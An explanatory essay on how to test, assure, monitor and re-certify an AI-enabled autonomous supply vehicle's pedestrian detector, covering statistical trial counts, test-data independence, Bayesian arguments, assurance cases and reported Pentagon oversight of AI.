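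Tests of ordinary military equipment have the same difficulty. In an example from the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), testers want 80 per cent confidence that a system is at least 81 per cent reliable. If they run eight trials, the system must succeed in all of them, and it needs a true reliability of about 97 per cent to have a 79 per cent chance of doing so. If they run 400 trials, a true reliability of 84 per cent gives it about the same chance of passing.

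Planners can set the acceptable chance of each error before testing. The operational test of the Longbow Apache helicopter compared its hit rate with the older Apache's. The planners accepted a 10 per cent chance of finding an improvement that did not exist, and a 10 per cent chance of missing a real improvement of ten percentage points. This required about 325 opportunities to fire for each type of helicopter. Detecting an improvement of five points with the same chances of error would have required about 1,300 for each type.

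Tests of the size calculated this way are often too expensive to run. The National Research Council also considers a planned purchase of 1,000 missiles that should come within lethal range of their targets 80 per cent of the time. Estimating that figure to within five percentage points, with 90 per cent confidence, would use up about 148 of them. When a programme can't afford the calculated test, its manager and the testers negotiate and usually settle on a smaller one. That may be unavoidable, but someone should then recalculate the two error rates for the smaller test and show them to the official who accepts the risk.

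### What another trial is worth

The National Research Council proposes a different way to set the number of trials, based on decision theory. Under this approach, testing continues until another trial would cost more than the wrong decisions it would prevent.

Suppose the base thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the detector is a bad one, which misses 1 encounter in 500, and that otherwise it never misses. Accepting the bad one would cost £1 million, and each staged encounter costs £10. The first encounter has a 0.1 × 0.002 chance of exposing a bad detector, so it is worth £200. Later encounters are worth less, because a bad detector would probably have failed already:

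value of the next encounter = £200 × 0.998^n,

where n is the number of encounters already in the plan. The value falls to £10 at about 1,500 encounters, and the base should stop there. If the mistake would cost £10 million, the base should stop at about 2,650. A tenfold increase in the harm doesn't even double the test, which fits the council's remark that precise cost estimates often matter little.

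The trade-offs are still awkward to state, because somebody has to compare a soldier's life with a testing budget, and money spent testing one system can't be spent testing another. The council accepts that these judgements are subjective and wants them made explicit.

The two methods can also call for different numbers of tests. A detector exactly at the commander's limit would get through 1,500 encounters without a miss 47 per cent of the time, so passing the cheaper test would not show that a detector meets the limit. Where the commander has promised pedestrians a particular level of safety, the limit should determine how many tests are needed, since otherwise an expensive test would become a reason to expose people to more risk. Balancing costs is better suited to late deliveries to the cooks, because the base can change the schedule if it is wrong about those.

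Under either method, testers can save money by stopping early according to rules they wrote beforehand. In a zero-failure test, a detector that misses one person in ten will fail after about ten encounters, so testers need not stage the other 5,980. The council wanted testers to use such sequential designs more widely, although it recognised that they are hard to fit around fixed bookings for soldiers and test ranges.

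### Trials that are not independent

All these figures assume independent trials. Testers can reach 5,990 very quickly by counting frames, but frames from one encounter are nearly copies of each other. For m frames with an average correlation of ρ between them, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent frames:

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

So 100 frames with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to 100/90.1, or about 1.1, independent frames. Filming the same person for another hour would hardly help, because that number can never exceed 1/ρ.

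Whole encounters can be correlated too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews several reasons why failures cluster. Conditions that cause failures, such as fog, tend to last for a while. An early failure can corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely. The environment may also become steadily more difficult.

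Suppose the detector's misses come in runs of five on average. If its miss rate is at the limit of 0.0005, a run starts only about once in 10,000 encounters, so the detector has a 55 per cent chance of getting through 5,990 encounters without a miss. The base would need about 30,000 encounters to bring that chance down to 5 per cent.

Salako and Zhao included doubts about independence in their calculations and found that assuming independence isn't always optimistic. They also found cases where a test with no failures justified less confidence than one with a few. This can happen because a few isolated failures are evidence that failures don't cluster, whereas if there are no failures, the first cluster may not have occurred yet.

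It can also be hard to tell whether a trial succeeded. If the vehicle brakes and nobody is hurt, that doesn't prove it needed to brake. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how analysts can use data from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They also warn about logs that record a failure but not its type. Four failures in 50,000 decisions could be four needless stops or four failures to detect a person. In their calculations, even an assessor who tried to interpret such a log cautiously could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Recording the type at the time takes little effort, and recovering it later may be impossible.

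### Matching the conditions of use

A test supports claims only about conditions like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software's reliability can be defined only for a particular environment. In the earlier example of a foggy winter, the detector's overall miss rate was about 0.00078, well above the limit. The detector would pass a test that matched that winter's mix of conditions about 1 per cent of the time. It would pass a test run only in daylight, where it misses 1 in 10,000, 55 per cent of the time.

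The operational profile therefore has to exist before the test. In American defence, this is the Operational Mode Summary and Mission Profiles, which sets out the environment, levels of stress, sequence of missions and opportunities for maintenance, according to the National Research Council. For learned components, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, ask for a written procedure for drawing one random example at a time from the intended use. The procedure would have to specify the camera, roads, hours, seasons and who is likely to be there, because "pedestrians on the base" would be too vague.

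Testers who follow the profile exactly learn little about rare conditions. If 1 per cent of encounters happen in fog, only about 60 of the 5,990 will. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses no more than 2 per cent of people in fog, testers need 149 foggy encounters without a miss. They can stage more, as Nessler and colleagues allow, provided they weight each condition by its share of the profile when they calculate the overall rate.

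### Keeping the test data fresh

A detector can also pass because its developers know the test. Nessler and colleagues argue that testers should draw their examples at random after training, and that any leak of information about the test data invalidates the result, even if that information exists only in an engineer's memory. They reject using a fixed test set for certification because developers would eventually learn something about it.

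Of the four kinds of data in the Department of Defense manual on AI-enabled systems, only the independent test data can properly supply the 5,990 encounters:

| Dataset | Conditions in the manual | Value for the count |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Real, synthetic or both; not for evaluating operational performance | None |
| Validation | Developers use it to tune the model | None |
| Test | Shared between developers and testers, so that both evaluate the model in the same way | Little, once developers have seen it |
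| Independent test | No example in common with the other three; withheld from developers; representative of operations, with unfamiliar and possibly erroneous inputs | Full, if the examples are independent and their weights match the profile |

The manual also requires a trusted agent to help maintain the test data, and the independent set is expected to grow. New examples from the base could serve as the fresh sample that Nessler and colleagues want.

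Keeping the test encounters secret isn't enough if suppliers can retake the test. A detector exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If a supplier submits ten such versions, each to a fresh set of 5,990 encounters, the chance that at least one passes is 40 per cent. Reusing the same encounters also lets the developers learn a little about them from every verdict. The base should limit the number of attempts, or require a higher confidence level from a supplier that has already failed.

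Test agencies must also define what makes their data adequate. The manual gives two example criteria, diversity and sufficiency. Diversity is measured by how much the test data resemble the training data. A test set that closely resembles the training set may make the detector seem better than it is. Sufficiency depends on whether the data include the combinations of features found in operations. If the base has people pushing trolleys in fog, separate film of fog and of people pushing trolleys wouldn't be enough.

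Neither criterion specifies a number or can replace the count. Ten conditions that are each present or absent have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can include all four combinations of every pair of conditions. Those six tests might reveal a fault that thousands of ordinary encounters would not, but they could not show that the miss rate is below 0.0005.

### Where counting runs out

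Two papers from 1993 explain why this method fails for the most demanding systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an aircraft system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

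Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th and 130th failures, but the total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less.

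The supply vehicle is a much easier case, but only because the base can count the detector's misses. Showing that the vehicle meets the commander's limit by counting injuries would take 300,000 hours without a serious injury, or 15 years for a fleet of ten. Testing the detector takes 3,000 hours. This hundredfold reduction comes entirely from the credit given for the backup.

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He disagrees with engineers who conclude that nobody should quantify it at all. He also argues that engineers who merely follow a standard may overlook chances to reduce risk.

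Driving needs more testing than the supply vehicle but less than the aircraft. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

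Commercial fleets have since made such distances realistic. Waymo's researchers compared its driverless taxis with human drivers over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025 (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*). The taxis had significantly fewer crashes involving any injury, a serious injury or an airbag deployment. Their rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions was 96 per cent lower. This is strong evidence about injuries, although it comes from Waymo and depends on a fair choice of human benchmark.

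It is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the human rate in the RAND study, 56.7 million miles would produce only 0.6 fatal events on average, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 54 per cent chance of producing none. More miles will help, but the 275 million figure assumes that the car stays the same, and the company keeps changing its software.

### Simulation

A simulator can run 599,000 encounters without endangering anyone. The Department of Defense wants testers to pay particular attention to how faithfully the simulation represents the system and its surroundings.

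To count simulated encounters as if they were real, testers have to assume that the detector would perform the same in both. Suppose the simulator renders wet clothing badly, and the real detector misses a person in wet clothing in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. The detector could then pass a million simulated encounters and still have twice the permitted miss rate. To rule out a discrepancy as large as the commander's limit without further assumptions, testers would have to compare 5,990 real encounters with their simulated copies and find no case where the detector missed someone only in the real encounter, which would mean running the full real test anyway.

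Simulation is therefore better at finding failures, including by deliberate search, than at proving that they are rare. It can support a numerical claim when its differences from reality are well understood, for example when it replays recorded film with an altered braking distance. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety arguments for autonomous systems, recommend writing down each reason to doubt a claim, which they call a "defeater", and then answering it. The wet clothing would be a defeater for a claim based on simulation.

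### Evidence from before the test

The zero-failure rule does not use anything the base knew before the tests. Bayesian inference can use that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution over all possible miss rates. Nobody can justify every detail of that distribution, and when failures are rare, the invented details can determine the answer.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states a partial belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the detector meets an engineering goal stricter than the limit. The method considers every distribution that fits this belief and uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. If the test has no failures, that distribution puts the favourable belief, θ, exactly at the goal, ε, and the rest just above the limit, p. The number of trials is then approximately

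n = ln[C(1 − θ) / (θ(1 − C))] / (p − ε).

Here C really is a probability that the miss rate is within the limit. For the supply vehicle, with a goal of 0.00005 and C at 0.95, the results are:

| Prior confidence that the detector meets the goal | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 1,660 |
| 50 per cent | 6,540 |
| 10 per cent | 11,420 |

Zhao and colleagues made the same calculation for driverless cars, setting the goal at 100 times safer than human drivers. With 90 per cent prior confidence that the cars meet this goal, 69 million miles without a death would be enough to show that they are as safe as human drivers, compared with RAND's 275 million. With only 10 per cent prior confidence, it would take 476 million miles.

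The saving depends on where the prior confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, or on the verification of simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning. Engineers have much less evidence of this kind for a learned detector. If they are 90 per cent confident because the detector did well in last month's trial, and then count that trial among the 1,660 encounters, they are using the same evidence twice. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the goal, however long the test.

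Failures greatly increase the testing this method requires, because someone who believed that a system was nearly perfect has to revise that belief sharply when it fails. Zhao and colleagues consider a claim that self-driving cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, after 43 deaths have occurred. The classical method needs about 5 billion miles to support the claim, and the conservative one, with 90 per cent prior confidence, needs about 79 billion.

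Evidence from an earlier version can help, but how much depends on how confident engineers are that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are 99 per cent confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles. If they are only 80 per cent confident, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed when they started with 90 per cent confidence that it met the goal. Engineers therefore need specific evidence about the new version, and a belief that it is probably an improvement is a poor substitute.

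### Independent backups

The credit for the backup assumes that its failures are independent of the detector's. Butler and Finelli regard that kind of assumption as the weak point of fault-tolerant software. Experiments can't confirm independence at very low failure rates, and Butler and Finelli also cite trials of separately written programs as grounds for doubt.

The same difficulty appears in the supply vehicle's figures. The engineers claim that the backup fails on no more than 1 in 100 of the detector's misses. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, they need 299 misses in which the backup always works. A detector at the limit misses once in 2,000 encounters, so they would need about 598,000 encounters, almost as many as the 599,000 they would need with no credit for the backup.

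Testers can avoid waiting for natural misses by creating them, either by switching off the detector on a closed road or by replaying the conditions in which it fails. This takes 299 trials instead of 598,000 encounters, but the staged misses must resemble the natural ones. If half of the natural misses happen in fog, about half of the 299 trials should too.

Littlewood and Rushby found another method, for a complex system with a very simple backup. In outline, the chance that both fail on a given occasion is at most the failure rate of the first multiplied by the probability that the second contains any fault. As *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains, an engineer can do the calculation with ordinary arithmetic. The assessor doesn't have to assume that the failures are independent, because a backup without faults works even when the first system fails.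 But the assessor needs good reasons to believe that the backup may be perfect, and must take care if doubts about the two systems are connected. The method doesn't apply to the vehicle's bumper sensor, because it is already known to fail 1 time in 100.

### Restricting the use

The base can also narrow the claim, for example by keeping the vehicle in the depot when there is fog. In the earlier example with 1 per cent of encounters in fog, the same detector's overall miss rate would fall from 0.00038 to about 0.00018, because the base would no longer use it where it does worst. Its chance of passing the 5,990-encounter test would rise from 10 to 34 per cent.

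Keeping people off the route allows a higher miss rate. If a fence cut encounters from two an hour to one every five hours, the detector could miss 1 in 200 and still meet the commander's tolerance, and testers would need only 598 encounters. Those would take as long to occur on the fenced road as 5,990 would without the fence, so testers would save time only by staging them. Another restriction is to start with a few vehicles, which limits the harm while evidence accumulates.

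Restrictions work only if people and machines follow them. A fence needs a gate for the fire engine, and somebody will leave the gate open. If the vehicle relies on a sensor to detect when fog is too thick, the base will need another set of trials to find out how often that sensor is wrong.

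## Deciding to use the system, and keeping the evidence valid

By the end of testing, the base has results on missed encounters, late deliveries and hours in the workshop. The commander has to weigh them together to decide whether to use the supply vehicle, and someone has to revisit that decision whenever the vehicle or the base changes.

### Organising the evidence around claims

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) starts from the same top claim for every system, which is that the system will do what its owners intend without unacceptable risk, within its defined scope and for as long as it stays in service. The paper is by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, several of whom work for the Pentagon's AI office.

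Before testing, developers describe the need, the system and its foreseeable misuse, and break the top claim into sub-claims. They decide what evidence each sub-claim requires, who will review it and who can accept it. They then assess the system, fix the problems they find, check that the fixes worked and add the results to the assurance case. They repeat this until reviewers have examined the case and the people authorized to accept its top claim have done so. Once the system is in use, staff monitor it, control which versions run where, deal with incidents and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes.

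The framework is meant to prevent gaps between separate reviews. In one example from the paper, a security team tests a robot for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board checks its mechanical reliability. Both are satisfied, but neither has noticed that a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously. Combining existing safety, security and test documents into one case should also save developers from repeating tests for different offices.

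Kapusta and colleagues don't set an acceptable level of risk or performance, and they leave the test methods and roles to each organisation. A base could therefore complete every step and accept a vehicle that injures someone every month, if the people responsible found that acceptable. The omission is reasonable because no single figure would suit both a post sorter and a gun, but the framework is only as strict as the limits people set when they use it. Kapusta and colleagues also describe it only briefly, and they acknowledge that programmes will need more detail before they can apply it.

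Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, add a rule for the decision itself:

take the action only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D).

Here Conf(D | E) is the confidence that the evidence, E, justifies the decision, D. The threshold, τ(D), is higher when a mistake would be worse, and the organisation has to set it in advance. The paper doesn't prescribe a way to calculate the confidence, so the rule is more useful for making the organisation commit to a standard before it decides than for computing whether the evidence meets it.

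### The supply vehicle's assurance case

For the supply vehicle, the top claim might be that it can deliver supplies on the base's roads, at up to 20 km/h, without seriously injuring more than one pedestrian per 100,000 hours. With invented results, the case could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Threshold | Evidence | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector rarely misses people | One encounter in 2,000 | No misses in 5,990 encounters | Met |
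| The backup works when the detector misses someone | 99 misses in 100 | 299 successes in 299 staged misses, all in clear weather | Not shown in fog |
| Deliveries are punctual | 95 per cent within an hour | 193 of 200 | Probably met |
| The vehicle is ready when needed | 90 per cent of the time | 92 per cent, counting re-testing | Met |
| Staff will notice if any of this changes | A working plan for monitoring and rollback | Plan written and rehearsed | Met |

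The evidence on deliveries is fairly thin, because a vehicle with a true success rate of only 94 per cent would do this well about one time in 12. Evidence this weak is tolerable when a mistake only means that lunch arrives late.

The backup is the weak point because nobody has tried it in fog, where half of the detector's misses happened in the earlier example. If the backup never worked in fog, it would fail in about half of all misses, and a detector at its limit would lead to a serious injury about every 2,000 hours, 50 times the accepted rate.

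Srivastava and Sah describe a similar difference between two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94 per cent accuracy. One introduced the model in random order to compare results with and without it, and recorded each time a clinician overruled it. The other let clinicians use it as they liked and kept only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can defend its decision to rely on the model, though the model may be equally good in both.

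### What to do about the weak branch

The base could refuse the vehicle and keep its trucks. That makes sense if nothing else would bring the risk within the limit, but cheaper remedies are available here.

It could restrict the vehicle to clear weather. The claim would then no longer cover fog, but the case would need a new sub-claim that staff recognise fog and call the vehicle in. If there is fog 1 per cent of the time, the share of ordered deliveries that arrive on time would fall from 96.5 to about 95.5 per cent over a year, still above the threshold. The share would be much lower in a foggy week, so the base should keep a truck available.

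A safeguard such as a radar that works in fog would keep the deliveries moving. But the radar would need its own evidence, including a count of how often it stops the vehicle needlessly. Limiting the vehicle to walking pace in fog is simpler and would make any collision less severe.

Testers could also gather the missing evidence by switching off the detector on a closed road and driving the vehicle toward a dummy in fog. Under the restriction, the base can use the vehicle in clear weather while the tests continue.

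Finally, an official with the necessary authority could accept the residual risk. The record should name that person, not just the base, and state what nobody has tested, how bad the result could be, why the benefit justifies the risk and when the acceptance expires. If the trucks had all broken down and the clinic needed blood, acceptance might be justified for a week, but it would be hard to justify for a year when a few days of tests could settle the matter.

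### When one result can make up for another

Suppose another supplier's vehicle makes 99.5 per cent of its deliveries on time but fails to detect one person in 1,000, twice the limit. A weighted score might rank it first, even though its punctuality benefits the cooks and doesn't compensate the pedestrians who are injured.

A high decision threshold could also explain both results. Adding them into a single score would then reward the supplier for the setting that makes the vehicle dangerous.

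As with detectors, the base can trade one measure against another when choosing among vehicles that stay within every limit. For example, it can choose a more punctual vehicle over one that needs fewer repairs. The base can also relax thresholds that are its own preferences. If it wanted 90 per cent availability from ten vehicles and got 87, it could buy an eleventh and have as many ready as it had planned. The injury limit is not one of these preferences, because it protects people who take no part in the purchase.

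Srivastava and Sah likewise separate deciding whether a system may operate from deciding whether to spend more money on it. If a vehicle is safe enough to run but no better than a truck, the base may use it but has no reason to buy more. Evidence for spending more has to show what the system caused, for example through a randomised comparison.

### What ten Pentagon projects reported

GAO's October 2026 review is a rare look at how defence organisations handle these questions. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services, two intelligence agencies and two commands, and asked each about one selected use of AI. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and the case summaries were current to March 2026.

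Six respondents said that their offices had identified risks in operational use. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's tenets for responsible AI. A 2021 memo set out these tenets, which include verification and real-time monitoring. Seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know whether there would be any.

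The answers on requirements matter because testers can enforce only the limits in the requirements. The three "don't know" answers affect the part of Kapusta and colleagues' top claim that covers the system's whole life, because a test before deployment provides little evidence about the years after it.

GAO cautions that these ten cases don't represent the whole department. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the director of the review said that some projects were at an early stage, so a few answers may have been premature. She also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction.

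Staffing was a clearer problem. The division that supports responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The department's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In the survey described in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps said that the tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that it had too little information about the data and algorithms in suppliers' proprietary models. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage.

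### The dispute over speed

The Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy on 9 January, after the survey closed, so the answers describe practice before the strategy took effect. In the strategy, the department accepts "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly, and lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to fielding AI. It also creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department aims to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

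The argument is that military AI is a race, that models months old are out of date, and that soldiers who use a system will send back useful feedback within days. The strategy still calls for measures of mission impact, but it moves more of the evaluation to the field. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated the general idea in a speech quoted by Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

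The department had already cut its operational test office, DOT&E. The Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025) limited the office, which had 126 authorised civilian posts, to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The department argued that redundant and non-statutory work was slowing the delivery of the best systems, and promised savings of more than $300 million a year. Civilian posts were back up to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times, but the number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of those programmes had finished testing or ended, so the cuts don't account for the whole fall.

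GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff took on more programmes than they could handle, some outside their expertise, and lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. They told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times notes that GAO did not report a confirmed case of this, which is some reassurance, although a smaller test office is also less likely to find such cases.

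In August, Senator Warren (2026) published a letter complaining that the department had produced no analysis to justify the cuts and that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Their removal makes it harder for outsiders to check either side's argument.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, accept that many of the old barriers needed to go, but argue that the department hasn't built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. In May 2026 the number of authorised suppliers of frontier models on its most secret networks rose from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars, but named no office to do the work and directed no money to it. Kane and Chaudhry also say the department missed its own July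 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects.

They argue that rushed evaluation will slow adoption, because operators will distrust and work around a model if nobody has established where it fails. This is plausible, but they give no evidence that it has happened. They also warn of the opposite problem, that operators will defer too readily to fluent advice. Testing with real operators could show which problem is more common.

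The disagreement about methods is smaller than it sounds. In December 2025, GAO also called for iterative testing, continuing feedback from users and earlier involvement of testers, and the department agreed fully with seven of its 13 recommendations. A short deadline isn't necessarily a problem either. The base could repeat its 5,990 staged encounters in 100 hours if a crew and a closed road were ready, but it might need months if they weren't. Shortening deadlines while cutting the staff who could meet them is therefore harder to defend than doing either alone.

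The case for speed is strongest where a mistake is easy to reverse. A poor tool for drafting supply orders wastes some time before somebody withdraws it, but a detector that overlooks children can do irreversible harm before the feedback arrives.

### Which changes undermine which results

Even thorough evidence describes a particular version of the system in particular conditions. Some changes to either are obvious, such as a new camera. Others are gradual, and engineers call these drift. The army may issue a winter coat that is new to the detector, or scratches may slowly build up on the camera lens.

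| Change | Results that need new evidence | Results that usually survive |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Misses, needless stops, the backup's record on the new misses | Braking distance, repair times |
| New camera | The same, plus the delay from camera to brake | Braking distance, loading times |
| New barracks on the route | Encounters per hour and the mix of conditions | Miss rates in familiar conditions |
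| Higher speed limit | Misses, braking distance, severity of collisions | The detector's scores on recorded images |
| Drift | Misses in the conditions that have changed | Most mechanical results |

A higher speed can increase misses even if the detector doesn't change, because the vehicle needs an earlier report to stop. A change can also leave a result valid but no longer sufficient. In the earlier example, the limit tightened to one miss in 10,000 because of a new barracks, and 5,990 encounters without a miss aren't enough to show that the system meets it.

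An assurance case makes these effects easier to trace if each piece of evidence is labelled with the software version, equipment and conditions that produced it. Staff can then look up which branches of the case depend on what has changed.

### How often to test again

Lanus and colleagues distinguish three test schedules. A single test at the end of development suits a system that never changes. Periodic tests, for example every night after retraining, suit a system that engineers update at intervals. A system that keeps learning in use needs almost continuous testing. Since nobody can test every input, particular events have to trigger the tests, and testers need a baseline and enough history to recognise drift.

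Periodic testing misses faults if updates come more often than tests. Suppose the supplier updates the detector every month and the base tests it every third month. People then rely on the detector for their safety while two of every three versions go untested, and a fault introduced in the first update after a test can remain for two months. Testing each new version before release avoids this. The base should also test at fixed intervals between updates, because the roads and people change even when the software doesn't.

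### Monitoring and rollback

Monitoring can reveal problems between tests, but it reveals large ones much faster than small ones. Suppose the bumper sensor records every person the detector misses. A fleet of ten vehicles runs for about 385 hours a week, so if the detector were performing right at the limit, the fleet would record a miss roughly every two and a half weeks. The base decides to suspend the detector if the fleet's sensors record three misses in a week.

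| True miss rate | Chance of suspension in a given week | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 0.7 per cent | 2.7 years |
| Twice the limit | 4 per cent | 23 weeks |
| Ten times the limit | 74 per cent | Under 10 days |

The base would notice a tenfold increase quickly, but a doubling could go unnoticed for months. A doubling does less harm each week, though, and over 23 weeks it adds about 0.09 expected serious injuries, assuming the backup still works as well as before. The base could catch a doubling sooner with a second rule that counts misses over a longer period. It should also track needless stops, encounters per hour and the detector's usual range of scores, any of which may change before somebody gets hurt.

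Each trigger needs an action and a person responsible for it. If the trouble began with an update, the base can return to the previous version, but only if staff have kept it and the equipment still matches. If the camera has changed, there is no evidence of how the old detector performs with the new camera. Returning to the old version also doesn't help much with drift, because it would have to handle the same new coats. In that case, the base can slow the vehicles or take them off the affected road until the engineers have retrained the detector.

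### Expanding in stages

Using the system in stages gathers evidence from real conditions while limiting how many people an undiscovered fault could hurt. The evidence so far can determine how long the next stage lasts.

Suppose testers have staged only 750 encounters and the system missed none. At 95 per cent confidence, the miss rate is below about 0.004. With two encounters an hour and a backup that fails in 1 of every 100 misses, the vehicle would seriously injure someone at most about once every 12,500 hours. If the commander will accept 0.03 expected injuries in a stage, the first stage can last 375 hours.

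That stage adds about 750 encounters. If the detector misses nobody, the upper bound halves, and the next stage can last twice as long for the same 0.03 injuries. A third stage, twice as long as the second, brings the total to 6,000 encounters, which is enough to support the original limit. If the detector missed someone, testers would pause the sequence to recalculate the bound.

On these figures, the three stages take 2,625 hours and could cause up to 0.09 injuries on average, compared with about 0.05 from the trucks in the same time. Staged use may therefore expose people to more risk than waiting would, and somebody has to accept that risk. An attendant with a stop button could walk beside the vehicle in the early stages, when the least evidence is available.

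### Changes agreed in advance

A full review of every update would discourage suppliers from fixing small faults. A 2022 change in the law allowed the FDA, which regulates medical devices, to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. Under the FDA's final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker can then carry out those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

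The base could agree on a similar plan with its supplier. The plan might allow retraining on new film from the base, provided the network structure, camera and computer stayed the same. It would specify the tests each new version must pass and require the base to keep the old version if the new one failed. The plan would not cover a new camera or a higher speed limit, which would need a separate decision.

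The main benefit is that everyone agrees on the tests before seeing the results. The weakness is that reviewers approve a method without knowing what it will produce, so poor tests would let a series of poor detectors through. Each version should also meet the commander's original limit, whatever the previous version achieved. If the plan instead let each version miss up to 10 per cent more people than the last, the miss rate could more than double after eight updates.

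### Retraining the detector: what to repeat and what to keep

Suppose the supplier retrains the detector to recognise people behind loaded trolleys, without changing the camera, computer or network structure. The 5,990 encounters without a miss were with the old detector, so the base can't simply apply that result to the retrained one.

If the supplier has never seen the recordings, testers may be able to reuse them by running the new detector on them and checking when it reports each person. However, the vehicle in the recordings started to brake when the old detector reported the person, so the rest of each recording shows a slowing vehicle. Testers therefore have to stage an encounter again if the new detector reports the person later than the old one did. If this happened in 60 of the 5,990 encounters, a crew could repeat them in about an hour, instead of spending 100 hours on the full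 set. Testers should also add encounters with trolleys and anything else that has become common since the filming.

The decision threshold needs to be chosen again on validation data, because a score of 0.01 from the new detector may not mean the same as 0.01 from the old one.

The backup's hardware tests remain valid, but its results on the old detector's misses no longer apply. The new detector may work well in fog but miss people who crouch, and the bumper sensor may also have trouble detecting them. Testers need to find out when the new detector misses people and run the backup trials in those conditions.

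A new delivery trial is probably unnecessary. The base can estimate how often the new detector would cause needless stops by running it on a working vehicle and recording its outputs while the old detector still controls the brakes. If needless stops rose from an average of 0.2 per run to 0.3, then by the earlier formula about 96 per cent of runs would be on time instead of 98, which is still above the threshold. The base can keep its figures for loading times and for how long supervisors take to release the vehicle, unless supervisors find the new stops harder to judge.

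Supervisors should repeat the short test of whether they can predict when the vehicle will stop. The delay from camera to brake is also worth a brief check, in case the supplier compressed the model differently. The measurements of the brakes, radio stop, battery, mechanical repairs and encounters per hour can be kept.

The official's signature covered the old detector, so the new version needs a new signature. The base can then install the new version on one vehicle and keep the old version ready on the other nine.
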